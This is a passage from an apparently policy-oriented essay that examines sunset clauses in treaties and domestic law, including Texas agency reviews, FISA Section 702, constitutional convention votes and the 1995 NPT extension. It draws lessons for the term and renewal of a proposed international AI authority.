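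By 2010 governments had renegotiated only 177 investment treaties, about a quarter of them in the treaty's first nine years, before the usual date. Haftel and Thompson estimated that 28% of treaties with a new member of the European Union would change within thirty years, compared with 16% of other treaties. Claims by investors also made renegotiation more likely, with an estimated chance of 15% if neither government had faced a recent claim and 25% if the two had faced at least three in the previous three years. South Africa, for example, rethought its investment treaties after European investors challenged its rules on black ownership in mining, even though the parties settled the case.

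Claims against other countries did not make renegotiation more likely. A rise in the worldwide number of claims may have made it slightly less likely. Governments seem to have learned only from their own disputes.

This supports the part of Koremenos's theory about learning, and it suggests that states need help to learn. If members of an AI authority had a formal way to contest its decisions, they would probably arrive at a renewal with a better idea of what they wanted to change. But nearly all the treaties had a similar initial term, so the study cannot show how much less renegotiation there would have been without one.

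### Whom an end date helps

In Koremenos's 2001 model, the second negotiation reflects what the states have learned, while their relative power stays the same. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, instead assumes that at least one state expects to be stronger later. Under a permanent treaty, that state would give up the better terms it could get in future, so it will ask for a larger share now, a sunset clause or an easy means of exit.

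The coffee case seems to fit this account better than it fits the learning model, since the African exporters wanted a short agreement because their production was growing. Investment treaties fit the account less well, as Haftel and Thompson found no sign that a government renegotiated more often as its economy caught up with its partner's.

If Meyer is right, an end date favours whoever will be stronger when it arrives. Among states, that might be a latecomer that expects to catch up in AI, or a leader that expects its lead to widen. It would be more worrying if the authority itself were gaining strength. An authority that had spent ten years building ever more capable systems would have a far stronger bargaining position with its members than at its founding, and might welcome the chance to renegotiate.

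Learning can also end an agreement that was worth keeping. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favours one of its two members, though at first neither knows which. The favoured member occasionally receives a reward, such as a favourable ruling in a dispute. Either member can end the agreement at any time by leaving.

Suppose two members would each get 1 a year on their own. Inside the agreement, the favoured member gets 4 a year on average and the other gets nothing. The agreement is worth having because it raises their combined total from 2 to 4. Yet neither will join unless it thinks it has at least a 25% chance of being favoured. If both believe one has an 80% chance and the other 20%, the agreement never starts. If it does start, the first ruling reveals who is favoured, and the other member leaves. Bowen and colleagues see something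 like this in the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which the United States disabled in 2019 after repeatedly losing cases over its use of protective tariffs.

The model implies that when an agreement also benefits non-members, the best rulings may be the slowest ones that still persuade members to join, because members who do not know they are losing have no reason to leave. By the same reasoning, a thorough review could be harmful because it might show members that they are losing.

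Koremenos and Bowen's group disagree about learning mainly because states can adjust the terms in her model but not in theirs. In the example above, if the favoured member handed half of its 4 to the other, both would be better off than if they parted. Coffee quotas made this sort of compensation easy because they came in percentages. An AI authority could probably share out votes, revenue or access to its systems in the same way. It would be much harder to compensate a state that believed it had lost military superiority because of the agreement.

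### The last years of a term

An approaching end date also changes how members behave while the treaty is still in force. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year to each member and cheating brings a single gain of 3, after which the others stop cooperating. A member does better by cooperating when ten years remain, but by cheating when only two remain. Members can foresee this, so they expect cooperation to break down before the treaty ends, which tempts them to cheat even earlier. In theory, cooperation can unravel back to the treaty's first day.

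The prospect of renewal prevents this. A member that cheats on the last day of a ten-year term gains 3 but loses its chance of another ten years of cooperation, so it will comply as long as it puts the chance of renewal above 30%. Secretly building a far more capable AI system might bring a much larger gain. If the gain were 8, the member would comply only if it put the chance of renewal above 80%.

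An expiry date can encourage reform because doubt about renewal gives members a reason to offer concessions, but that doubt also gives them less reason to obey the rules in the meantime.

Harstad describes a second effect, on investment. In his climate model, countries agree on emissions caps but decide for themselves how much to spend on green technology. A country that has spent heavily can cut its emissions cheaply, so at the next talks the others press it to accept a tighter cap. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Countries expect this pressure, so they invest less as the talks approach.

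A long agreement limits the damage to its final period, but in a series of very short agreements every period is a final one, and all the countries can end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. This is most likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Harstad concludes that a shorter agreement needs to require deeper cuts so that countries still invest.

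Several other models of climate talks produce the same hold-up problem, so the theory looks fairly solid, but the evidence from real talks is weaker. Harstad's example is a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage in renewable energy. A similar problem could arise with AI. Other states might expect a state that had spent heavily on monitoring its data centres to accept stricter limits than their own, which could discourage such spending. Developers would have the opposite incentive, as Finke warned, and could stockpile chips to use once the limits lapsed.

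A short term can still be useful when important countries have not joined, because it avoids settling everything without them. It may even encourage them to join. In one version of Harstad's model, if a country stays out, the members sign only a short agreement and all invest little under it. That also hurts the country outside, which would have benefited from their technology. Simpler climate models predict a group of at most three members, but this threat can hold together a much larger one. The threat works only if the absent country cares about what the others would have achieved, and a government that opposes global regulation of AI may not care about that.

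Harstad thinks old commitments should stay in force as the default while the parties negotiate new ones, rather than expire. A strict default then rewards countries that have prepared for it, because they can live with it if the talks fail, while unprepared countries badly need a deal. In his model, it is best to set the default caps stricter than anyone wants and relax them later. An observer might mistake these planned relaxations for repeated broken promises.

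This suggests that the limits on AI developers and the powers of the authority that enforces them should have different defaults if the talks fail. The limits could stay in force, so that nobody would gain by cheating or stockpiling chips near the end of a term. The authority could fall back to a reduced mandate that let it check compliance but not impose new restrictions, so that it could not use the fear of a lapse to demand more power. None of these models covers both parts at once. Under this arrangement, members happy with the old limits would also have little reason to agree to new ones.

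## Sunset laws and automatic constitutional votes within states

Governments have used expiry dates much more in domestic law than in treaties. Since 1976, American states have given hundreds of agencies an end date. Congress has long passed laws that lapse unless it renews them, and fourteen states must periodically ask voters whether to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution. These cases involve similar procedures used many times within one legal system, where courts can enforce the date and a legislature can replace whatever lapses. But controlled comparisons are rare. Lawmakers tend to put end dates on measures they doubt, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without the date.

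When a sunset date arrives, a law or agency can expire, have its powers changed, or be renewed unchanged. Reformers mostly want to change its powers, but they rely on the threat of expiry to do so.

### How Texas reviews its agencies

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, partly under pressure from Common Cause, a citizens' lobby highly critical of the growing bureaucracy. About half of the states adopted some version of the law (Gersen, *Temporary Legislation*, 2007).

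Texas followed in 1977 and still uses the system, which the Sunset Advisory Commission describes in *Sunset in Texas* (2025). State law gives most agencies a sunset clause, typically with a 12-year term. Up to two years before the term ends, the agency writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then investigate, and anyone who deals with the agency can send them confidential comments. The staff first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. They also ask whether it does anything the law does not authorise and whether it handles complaints promptly.

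The staff publish a report, and the commission holds a public hearing at which the agency responds. The commission's ten legislators and two members of the public vote on what to recommend. Their recommendations go into a bill, which both houses can amend and the governor can veto. If no bill becomes law, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

Since 1977 the commission has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes. Texas has abolished 42 of them, about 7%, and merged another 54. The legislature much more often keeps an agency and changes it. Since 2001 it has passed 80% of the changes in law that the commission recommended. When the Alcoholic Beverage Commission came up for review in 2018–19, Texas still regulated alcohol largely under laws from 1935. The review led Texas to cut the number of kinds of licence and permit from 75 to 36. Renewals with no changes seem to be unusual,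 since the 13 reviews that ended in 2025 produced 100 changes in law and 106 instructions to managers.

These are the commission's own figures, and it has an interest in looking useful. Many of the changes are small, such as better monitoring of contracts. The commission reports savings of $1.1 billion since 1985, or less than $30 million a year, which is very little for a state of that size. The legislature can also amend an agency's laws at any time, so it might have made some of these changes without a review.

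Even when legislators abolish an agency, its work often continues elsewhere. In 2025 they let the Texas Lottery Commission expire. The sunset review had found it too passive, and the state was still dealing with a scandal over a group that had bought nearly every possible combination to win a $95 million jackpot. But the legislature also passed a bill that moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, adopted many of the review's recommendations and gave the lottery a new expiry date in 2029. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, found in an older count that 41 of 78 dissolved agencies had passed their work to another agency.

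The commission's staff write the first set of proposals, and the agency can only respond to them, so it has less chance to exploit legislators' fear of losing it than if it drafted its own renewal. The founders of an AI authority could copy this arrangement by giving the review to a separate staff who answer to the members.

### Why several states gave the system up

Sunset laws fell out of favour quickly after the late 1970s. The reviews took up the time of agencies and legislative committees, while the benefits seemed small or uncertain. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

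Whether the reviews made agencies more accountable is still disputed. William Lyons and Patricia Freeman argued in 1984 that Tennessee's sunset law led legislators to review agencies more, but reviews are useful only if somebody acts on them. Texas may have kept its system partly because it has a permanent staff for the work, whereas a committee of busy legislators would have to learn about each agency from scratch. This is a guess, because nobody has compared otherwise similar states with and without such a staff.

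Congress debated a general sunset law but never passed one. Unlike the Texas law, a bill that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979 relied on automatic votes. It would have scheduled a review of related agencies each year, after which the president would send Congress recommendations. If the responsible committees did nothing for a year, each house would automatically vote on the recommendations. This would have kept committees from blocking a reform by ignoring it, without abolishing agencies because Congress was slow. For an AI authority, a forced vote like this would avoid the risk of a sudden gap in control, but it would give members less reason to compromise.

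### The theory of temporary laws

Gersen notes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. As Elbridge Gerry recognized in the first Congress, a repeal normally needs both houses and the president, so any one of the three can preserve a permanent law that the other two want to end. If the law has an expiry date, any one of them can usually end it by withholding consent to its renewal. A federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. An expiry date reverses the effect of a Security Council veto in the same way, from preserving a measure to ending it.

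Like Koremenos, Gersen thinks an end date is most useful under uncertainty, because legislators can learn before they vote again. If a frightening event led them to overreact, the panic may also have faded by then. Lobbyists have more reason to be honest if they will face the same legislators in a few years. Gersen therefore thinks new risks should generally get temporary laws, and AI is clearly a new risk. He acknowledges, though, that legislators may examine a law less carefully because they know it is temporary.

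An expiry date can also delay reform. Few people will work politically to repeal a law in its second year if it expires in its third. Similarly, critics of an authority with a ten-year term might not challenge it in years eight and nine because they are waiting for the renewal.

Gersen also considers what a law is worth to those who lobby for it. If it brings them v a year, and they value each year at a fraction δ of the one before, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ). With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, that is 10. A five-year law is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1, so they should be willing to spend less than half as much on it. But they must pay again at every renewal. If they always win, their payments add up to the same 10 in today's terms, with each payment going to whoever holds office at the time. Legislators who want campaign contributions may therefore prefer temporary laws.

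Since the late 1970s, Congress has repeatedly extended a group of temporary tax provisions known as "extenders". Critics of temporary laws would expect this pattern. Kysar (2011) also argues that sunset dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

### The Patriot Act and the independent counsel

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, with some new safeguards.

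Section 215, which let the FBI demand business records, was one provision that kept an expiry date. Congress extended it several times with little change, while the government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the details. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, in June 2015, it lapsed briefly before Congress revived it with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has never restored it.

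Section 215 was therefore renewed unchanged, then substantially amended, and finally terminated. The sunset dates before 2013 had little effect because most people did not know what there was to object to. The leak might have led to reform even without a deadline, but the deadline meant that the programme's supporters could not win simply by stalling.

The independent counsel law of 1978 shows that an expiry date can also remove a check on power. After the Watergate scandal, Congress wanted senior officials to be investigated by prosecutors whom the president could not dismiss at will. A panel of judges chose each one at the attorney general's request. The law had a five-year term, and Congress renewed it with amendments in 1983 and 1987. Republicans, angry about the investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, blocked its renewal in 1992. Congress revived the law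 in 1994, with new controls on spending. Kenneth Starr's long investigation of President Clinton then turned many Democrats against it too, and it lapsed for good in June 1999.

Letting the law lapse may have been the right decision, since many people had come to think it gave prosecutors too much power and too little supervision. But both parties had seen their own leaders investigated, and they could end the law without voting against a watchdog. The Justice Department replaced it with special counsels whom the attorney general can overrule or dismiss. If an AI authority's inspectors needed renewal from the officials they inspect, those officials could let the inspectors' mandate lapse too. It might be safer to put an end date on the authority's powers and make the inspectors permanent.

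### What happened when Section 702 expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but the agencies don't need a warrant for each target. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies collect messages between these targets and Americans, and the FBI can search the results for an American's communications without a warrant, which critics have tried for years to change.

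Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 and has set a new end date at every renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally amended the law when renewing it.

| Date of decision | What Congress did | New term |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2012** | Renewed unchanged | Five years |
| **January 2018** | Renewed with limits on searches for Americans' data | About six years |
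| **December 2023** | Renewed unchanged | Four months |
| **April 2024** | Renewed with both new limits and wider powers | Two years |
| **17 April 2026** | Renewed unchanged | Ten days |
| **30 April 2026** | Renewed unchanged | Six weeks |
| **12 June 2026** | Let the section lapse | None |

The amendments are real, but some had little effect, so a renewal can't be judged by its text alone. The 2018 law required the FBI to get a warrant before looking at Americans' data in some criminal investigations. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the FBI never complied in the six years the rule lasted.

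In 2024 Congress banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and required the FBI's deputy director to approve most searches for information about politicians and journalists. The law also widened the range of companies that the government can order to help, and let agencies use the programme against drug trafficking. Supporters pointed to 56 changes that answered criticisms, according to CyberScoop, while opponents feared that the law had expanded the programme overall.

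*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI's own approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, probably contributed to the drop. The FBI may also have restrained itself because it knew the programme needed another vote, though the numbers alone cannot show that.

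The two-year term was due to end on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House lost votes on a five-year renewal and then on the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress instead extended the term to 30 April. The House next passed a three-year renewal, which its leaders planned to combine with an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency that some Republicans demanded. The Senate majority leader told reporters that this would be "very, very hard" to pass, according to ABC News (2026). Congress instead extended the term by another six weeks.

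Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the programme under him. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blamed Republican leaders for not allowing votes on reforms. The House rejected an extension on 11 June, and the section lapsed the next day.

The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders under the section stay valid until they expire, even if the section is no longer in force. The court had approved the latest set on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027. Yahoo tested a similar rule in 2008, during a gap between two surveillance laws, by refusing a government demand, but the court ordered it to comply.

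So a clause about existing orders had let the programme wind down over nine months instead of ending suddenly. This probably made it easier for members of Congress to vote no, because agencies would not lose the programme overnight. A similar clause for an AI authority could ease Madison's fear of an interregnum, since limits on training runs would outlast the authority itself. But the authority might then issue long-lasting orders just before its mandate ended, so its founders would need to cap how long any order could last, as Congress did at one year.

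The lapse has also led to a struggle over which Congress should decide the programme's future. Baratta (2026) argues in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the Democratic majority elected in November 2026 would probably reform the programme. Supporters in both parties want the outgoing Congress to restore it first, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups have objected that this would avoid a proper debate. The question was still open on 18 November. An end date does not guarantee a new majority the chance to reform a law, because incumbents can try to renew it while they still have the votes.

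### Asking voters for a new constitution

The automatic convention vote is probably the closest thing in American law to Jefferson's proposal. New York, Ohio and several other states ask voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, close to the 19 years Jefferson proposed, while others ask about every ten. If voters say yes, they elect delegates who can propose changes to any part of the constitution, and voters then accept or reject those changes. If they say no, the constitution stays as it is, so the procedure, unlike a sunset clause, cannot end anything by default.

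The automatic vote has sometimes led to substantial reform. Hawaii's voters chose to call a convention in 1976, and two years later they approved all 34 of its proposals, including a limit of two terms for governors and a new office to serve Native Hawaiians. Rhode Island's voters called the most recent convention of this kind in 1984. It put 14 questions on the ballot in 1986, and voters approved eight, including one that created an ethics commission with power over state officials. They rejected the other six, including a proposal against abortion, so calling a convention did not commit voters to accepting its proposals.

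Every automatic question since 1984 has failed, more than thirty in a row. In a few cases the rule for counting votes decided the result. In Hawaii in 1996 slightly more people voted yes than no, but the state's supreme court held that blank ballots counted towards the total, which left the yes side without a majority. In Maryland in 2010 the question failed for a similar reason, although about 54% of those who answered it said yes. Counting votes this way applies Madison's idea of tacit assent, since it treats people who don't answer as content with the existing rules.

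Michigan voters decide every 16 years whether to call a constitutional convention, and did so again on 3 November 2026. They had repeatedly refused to reopen their 63-year-old constitution, as House (2026) notes in *Michigan elections*. They refused again, with what Arney (2026), in *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved*, called a loud "no". On the same day, they approved by a wide margin a measure that limits political donations from utilities and government contractors.

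Michigan's voters were evidently willing to change how politics works when they could read the change in advance. To call a convention, they have to vote yes before they know what it will propose or who its delegates will be. Groups that the current constitution protects have a clear reason to campaign against a convention, while those who might gain from one do not yet know who they are. In New York in 2017, public-sector unions opposed a convention partly because the constitution guarantees their members' pensions, and about 83% of voters voted against it.

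These votes suggest that if an AI authority asked its members every decade whether to reopen its charter, they would usually say no. Reformers would have a better chance if the charter required a vote on specific amendments drafted and published beforehand. However, the members would be governments with expert staff, and they may be less wary of an open-ended negotiation than voters are.

### Brinkmanship and disclosure

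Critics of expiry dates have good evidence that deadlines attract unrelated demands, such as the attempt to attach a currency ban to Section 702. Texas had a more dramatic case in 2017, when several agencies were about to expire, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up the bill that would have extended them, because he wanted the House to pass limits on property taxes and a law on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies from expiring, and the toilet bill failed anyway.

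The Texas Public Policy Foundation makes a related complaint, that special interests use bills the legislature has to pass to enlarge government. It wants to narrow what a sunset review can change. That would leave interest groups with less to ask for, but it would also make the Texas system much less useful, since most of its results are amendments.

Supporters reply that a review can expose problems and change the rules even when nothing ends. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in 1787 about the two-year limit on army appropriations. He wrote that each vote in Congress would let the opposition rouse public attention and warn of danger. The Texas reviews fit his account well, because agencies must describe their own failings and the staff publish what they find. Surveillance law fits it less well, because Congress renewed Section 215 several times while its most important use was secret,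 and the FBI ignored a warrant rule that Congress had added to Section 702.

These American legislatures could at least refuse a renewal, whereas Hitler controlled the German parliament that renewed the Enabling Act of 1933. An AI authority would probably keep much of its work secret, for instance to stop dangerous methods from spreading. Its members would then need inspectors with access to that work well before the renewal date, or they would have to rely on the authority's own account when they voted.

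## The Non-Proliferation Treaty from its 25-year limit to the 2026 review

In 1995, the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had to decide how long it would last. A lapsed treaty would have been harder to replace than a lapsed American state agency, which the state can replace the following year. The treaty came into force in March 1970 and recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

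A global AI authority could have a similar membership, with a few states that possess a dangerous technology and many that have agreed to go without it. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons used the treaty's 25-year limit to demand concessions from the states that had them. They obtained several promises, but in exchange they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and the nuclear powers have only partly kept those promises.

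### Who wanted a time limit

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty of unlimited duration to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), the body in Geneva where governments negotiated the text. Italy's delegate, Caracciolo, objected that it was "not the lot of man to pledge eternity", according to the ENDC record. He said few treaties had outlived one generation, and feared that an unrealistic promise would weaken the treaty. Supporters of unlimited duration had argued that a short term would not give countries without nuclear weapons enough time to accept the idea of disarmament.

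Italy and West Germany both wanted the treaty to have a limited term, Italy partly out of concern for its own status. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* quotes a 1968 American intelligence report on how much Italians disliked the "second-class status" the treaty gave them. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every party that did not give notice, which would have let each government leave on a known date.

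The compromise was a single conference after 25 years, at which the parties would decide the treaty's future together. When the date came, Italy and Germany were among the countries that campaigned to make the treaty permanent, rather than using the conference as Caracciolo had imagined.

### What Article X.2 allowed

Under Article X.2, the conference had to decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The conference could not end the treaty at once, but choosing a single fixed period would have ended it when that period expired, because the article provided for only one such conference. The plural "periods" left room for a series of terms, with a decision between one term and the next.

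The decision needed a majority of all the parties. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The NPT Extension Conference*, a report on a planning workshop, pointed out that the number of votes required would therefore be the same however many attended. With 178 parties in 1995, it was 90. The requirement worried Western diplomats because barely half of the parties had attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994. With that turnout, nearly every state present would have had to vote for the same option.

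Article X.2 did not specify what would happen if no option won 90 votes. Lawyers could have argued either that the treaty continued until the parties chose or that it had expired. The 25 years had ended six weeks before the conference opened on 17 April, and governments still treated the treaty as binding. But nobody could be sure they would keep doing so after a failed vote.

The conference could change the treaty's duration but none of its other terms. Amendments go through a separate procedure in Article VIII, which requires the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, among others. States that wanted faster disarmament therefore could not write it into the treaty and could only offer their support on duration in exchange for promises in other documents.

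### The rival options

Governments came to New York with at least four serious ideas about how long the treaty should last.

| Option | Main supporters | When the treaty could end |
|---|---|---|
| **Indefinite extension** | The United States, Russia and their allies | Never, although single parties could withdraw |
| **One more fixed term, perhaps 10 to 15 years** | Nigeria | When the term ended |
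| **A series of terms, each needing a vote in favour** | South Africa, in January 1995 | At the end of any term, if too few parties voted to continue |
| **A series of 25-year terms, each starting automatically** | Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states | At the end of any term, if a majority voted to stop |

The two plans for a series of terms had opposite defaults. Suppose that after 25 years 80 parties wanted to continue, 60 wanted to stop and 38 stayed away. Neither side would have the 90 votes it needed. The treaty would end under South Africa's plan and continue under Indonesia's.

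Selezneva's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* describes a proposal from some supporters of a nuclear test ban. If the 1995 conference failed, the parties could extend the treaty for about two years and meet again once governments had concluded the test ban. The nuclear powers would then have had to agree to the ban before they got a permanent treaty. The proposal made little progress, mainly because Article X.2 provided for only one extension conference. A charter for an AI authority could avoid this problem by allowing members to grant a short extension and vote again.

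### The campaign for votes

In late 1994 the American government thought that only 50 to 60 states supported extending the treaty indefinitely. Its chief negotiator, Thomas Graham, then visited more than 50 countries. Most of the doubters belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 mainly developing countries, and Graham dealt with them one at a time so that they would not negotiate as a bloc. American officials wanted much more than a bare majority because they feared that a narrow win would leave the treaty without enough moral authority.

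South Africa mattered most. It had secretly built nuclear weapons under apartheid, given them up and joined the treaty in 1991, and Nelson Mandela's new government had great prestige among developing countries. President Clinton appealed to Mandela directly, while Vice-President Al Gore lobbied Mandela's deputy, Thabo Mbeki. By the time the conference opened, South Africa had dropped its plan for a series of terms and supported indefinite extension.

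Other governments came under heavier pressure. Mexico had just received a $20 billion American loan, and its negotiator, Miguel Marín Bosch, had wanted an extension of perhaps ten years. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) records a meeting where former delegates compared their memories with archive documents. According to that record, the White House asked Mexico's leaders to silence Marín Bosch and Venezuela's leaders to remove their chief delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat. Taylhardat left, and Venezuela switched to supporting permanent extension. Marín Bosch later recalled that Graham had never openly mentioned aid to him, but had hinted that a lasting treaty would help nuclear cooperation between their countries.

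Scholars disagree about how much this pressure mattered. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues that the United States outmanoeuvred its opponents and seized control of the whole non-proliferation regime. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, acknowledge the pressure but think most states had already decided that a lasting treaty was good for their security. They say the lobbying annoyed several governments that already agreed with its aim. Rauf was a member of the Canadian delegation, which led the drive for signatures, so he had some reason to play down the pressure.

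Non-aligned countries asked for a secret ballot to protect themselves from pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted an open vote. The two sides never agreed. Malaysia's delegate said afterwards that a secret ballot would have produced a different result, and Nigeria's delegate said much the same.

Meanwhile, Canada collected signatures for a one-sentence proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. It had 65 by 1 May, reached the necessary 90 on 4 May and presented the proposal with 103 the next day. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland supported indefinite extension but waited to sign because they feared that an early majority would remove any reason to negotiate about disarmament.

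### How the conference avoided a vote

Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, later wrote that a divided vote would have suggested that the parties had little confidence in their own treaty (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*). According to Onderco and Nuti, he would have preferred a series of 25-year terms. But once he saw that a majority wanted permanence, he concentrated on what the other parties could get in return.

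South Africa provided the basis for a deal. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, proposed stronger reviews and a statement of principles that parties could use as a "yardstick" for progress on disarmament. Dhanapala gathered a small group of about 25 delegations to draft a text based on the proposal. The non-aligned countries met separately in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April but failed to agree on an alternative, so the South African proposal became their best hope of gaining anything.

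Indonesia kept sponsoring its proposal for a series of 25-year terms, but it also improved the deal. It proposed that the preparatory meetings before each review last ten days instead of a week and discuss how to carry out the treaty. Its foreign minister, Ali Alatas, suggested adding cross-references between the documents so that nobody could treat permanence as a separate decision.

The wording of the extension was the hardest part. An early draft had the conference decide "by consensus" that a majority favoured permanence. Some delegations would not join a consensus for permanence, so Dhanapala removed "by consensus". Under the final text, the treaty would continue indefinitely, "as a majority exists" for that outcome. A government that disliked permanence could accept that the majority existed without approving of the outcome.

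Then 14 Arab states introduced a resolution that called on Israel to join the treaty. The United States refused to accept any text that singled out Israel. Egypt could not stop the extension, because Canada had enough signatures for it, but it could demand a vote and spoil the unanimity that Dhanapala and others wanted. It insisted that the conference vote on both the extension and the Middle East resolution or on neither. The compromise called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the region and did not name Israel. The Arab states would not sponsor this weaker version, so the United States, Russia and Britain did.

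On 11 May 1995, Dhanapala asked whether anyone objected to the three decisions. Nobody did, and he repeated the procedure for the Middle East resolution. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that the agreement was thin. Malaysia's delegate immediately said there was no consensus for indefinite extension. Nigeria, Egypt and Syria said they could not support it, and Iran called it a "conditional" extension. Canada's delegate called the result "permanence with accountability".

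Accounts of the conference give different numbers of participants, mostly because their figures come from different times. The treaty had 178 parties when the conference opened, and 175 of them took part. North Korea then withdrew, which left 174 when the conference adopted its decisions, though Dhanapala still spoke of 175 that day. Chile joined the treaty two weeks later, so some accounts give 179 parties. Selezneva says that 178 states attended, probably confusing the number of parties with the number present.

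### What the parties agreed

The decision to make the treaty permanent was legally binding, but the two decisions that accompanied it were only politically binding, so if one government ignored them, the others would still be bound by the treaty.

One of them strengthened the reviews. Article VIII.3 of the original treaty required a single review conference after five years and let a majority of the parties call others at five-year intervals. From 1995 the five-yearly conferences became a fixed commitment, normally with a preparatory meeting in each of the three years before. Those meetings had dealt mainly with procedure, but would now also discuss substance and make recommendations.

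The other decision set out principles and objectives. It called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, the only goal it gave a date. It also called for talks to start immediately on a treaty banning the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. The nuclear-weapon states also promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with the ultimate goal of eliminating them.

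The approaching deadline had also led to some concessions before the conference began. In the test-ban talks, the United States stopped demanding a right to leave the ban after ten years, and Britain and France stopped demanding permission for tests in exceptional circumstances. Six days before the opening, the Security Council adopted a resolution that noted promises by all five nuclear-weapon states about the security of countries without nuclear weapons. Many of those countries wanted legally binding guarantees that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. According to Onderco and Nuti, American officials had been prepared to consider such guarantees but never had to offer them. A more united opposition might therefore have obtained further concessions.

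### Which promises the nuclear powers kept

China tested a nuclear weapon on 15 May, four days after the extension. In June France announced up to eight more tests, and it carried out the first in September (Acronym Institute, 1995). Both governments still signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which met the parties' one firm deadline when it opened for signature in September 1996.

The test ban has never entered into force, however. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, and several other countries whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. It has still had a considerable effect. Between 1998 and the 2026 review, North Korea was the only country that openly carried out a nuclear test. By contrast, the talks on fissile material stalled almost as soon as governments agreed to hold them.

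The stronger review process disappointed its supporters even before the first review conference held under it. The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) describes the first three preparatory meetings. In 1997 delegates began drafting recommendations for the 2000 conference. In 1998 they could agree on almost nothing, partly because the United States and Egypt disagreed about the status of the Middle East resolution. In 1999 they settled the procedural questions and attached 38 unresolved amendments to their report. The institute had the impression that the nuclear-weapon states regretted agreeing to so much in 1995 and were trying to weaken the process.

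The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Israel remains outside the treaty. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it did not take place.

Progress on reducing arsenals is harder to judge. Malaysia's delegate complained in 1995 that the two largest nuclear powers had about 40,000 warheads, slightly more than in 1970. The world total has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Most of this reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and much of it would probably have happened without any promises at the NPT conference. But the decline contradicts the prediction that making the treaty permanent would remove all reason to disarm.

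### Did the other states give up their leverage?

Malaysia's delegate called permanence a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers. He and other opponents argued that these governments would have a reason to show progress on disarmament if they had to ask for an extension every 25 years, but could put it off forever under a permanent treaty. Egypt also objected that its own obligations would become permanent while Israel had none. Rydell (2005) reported in *The 1995 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Review and Extension Conference* that many states without nuclear weapons felt they had lost leverage.

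South Africa's delegate argued that a weaker treaty would seriously endanger the security of countries like his own and of the world. A state without nuclear weapons relies on the treaty to keep its neighbours from building them. If it expected the treaty to lapse in 2020, it might want to prepare a weapons programme well before then, and so might its neighbours. American officials had similar worries about Iran and Iraq. France's delegate said that permanence would increase the confidence countries need before they share nuclear technology or disarm.

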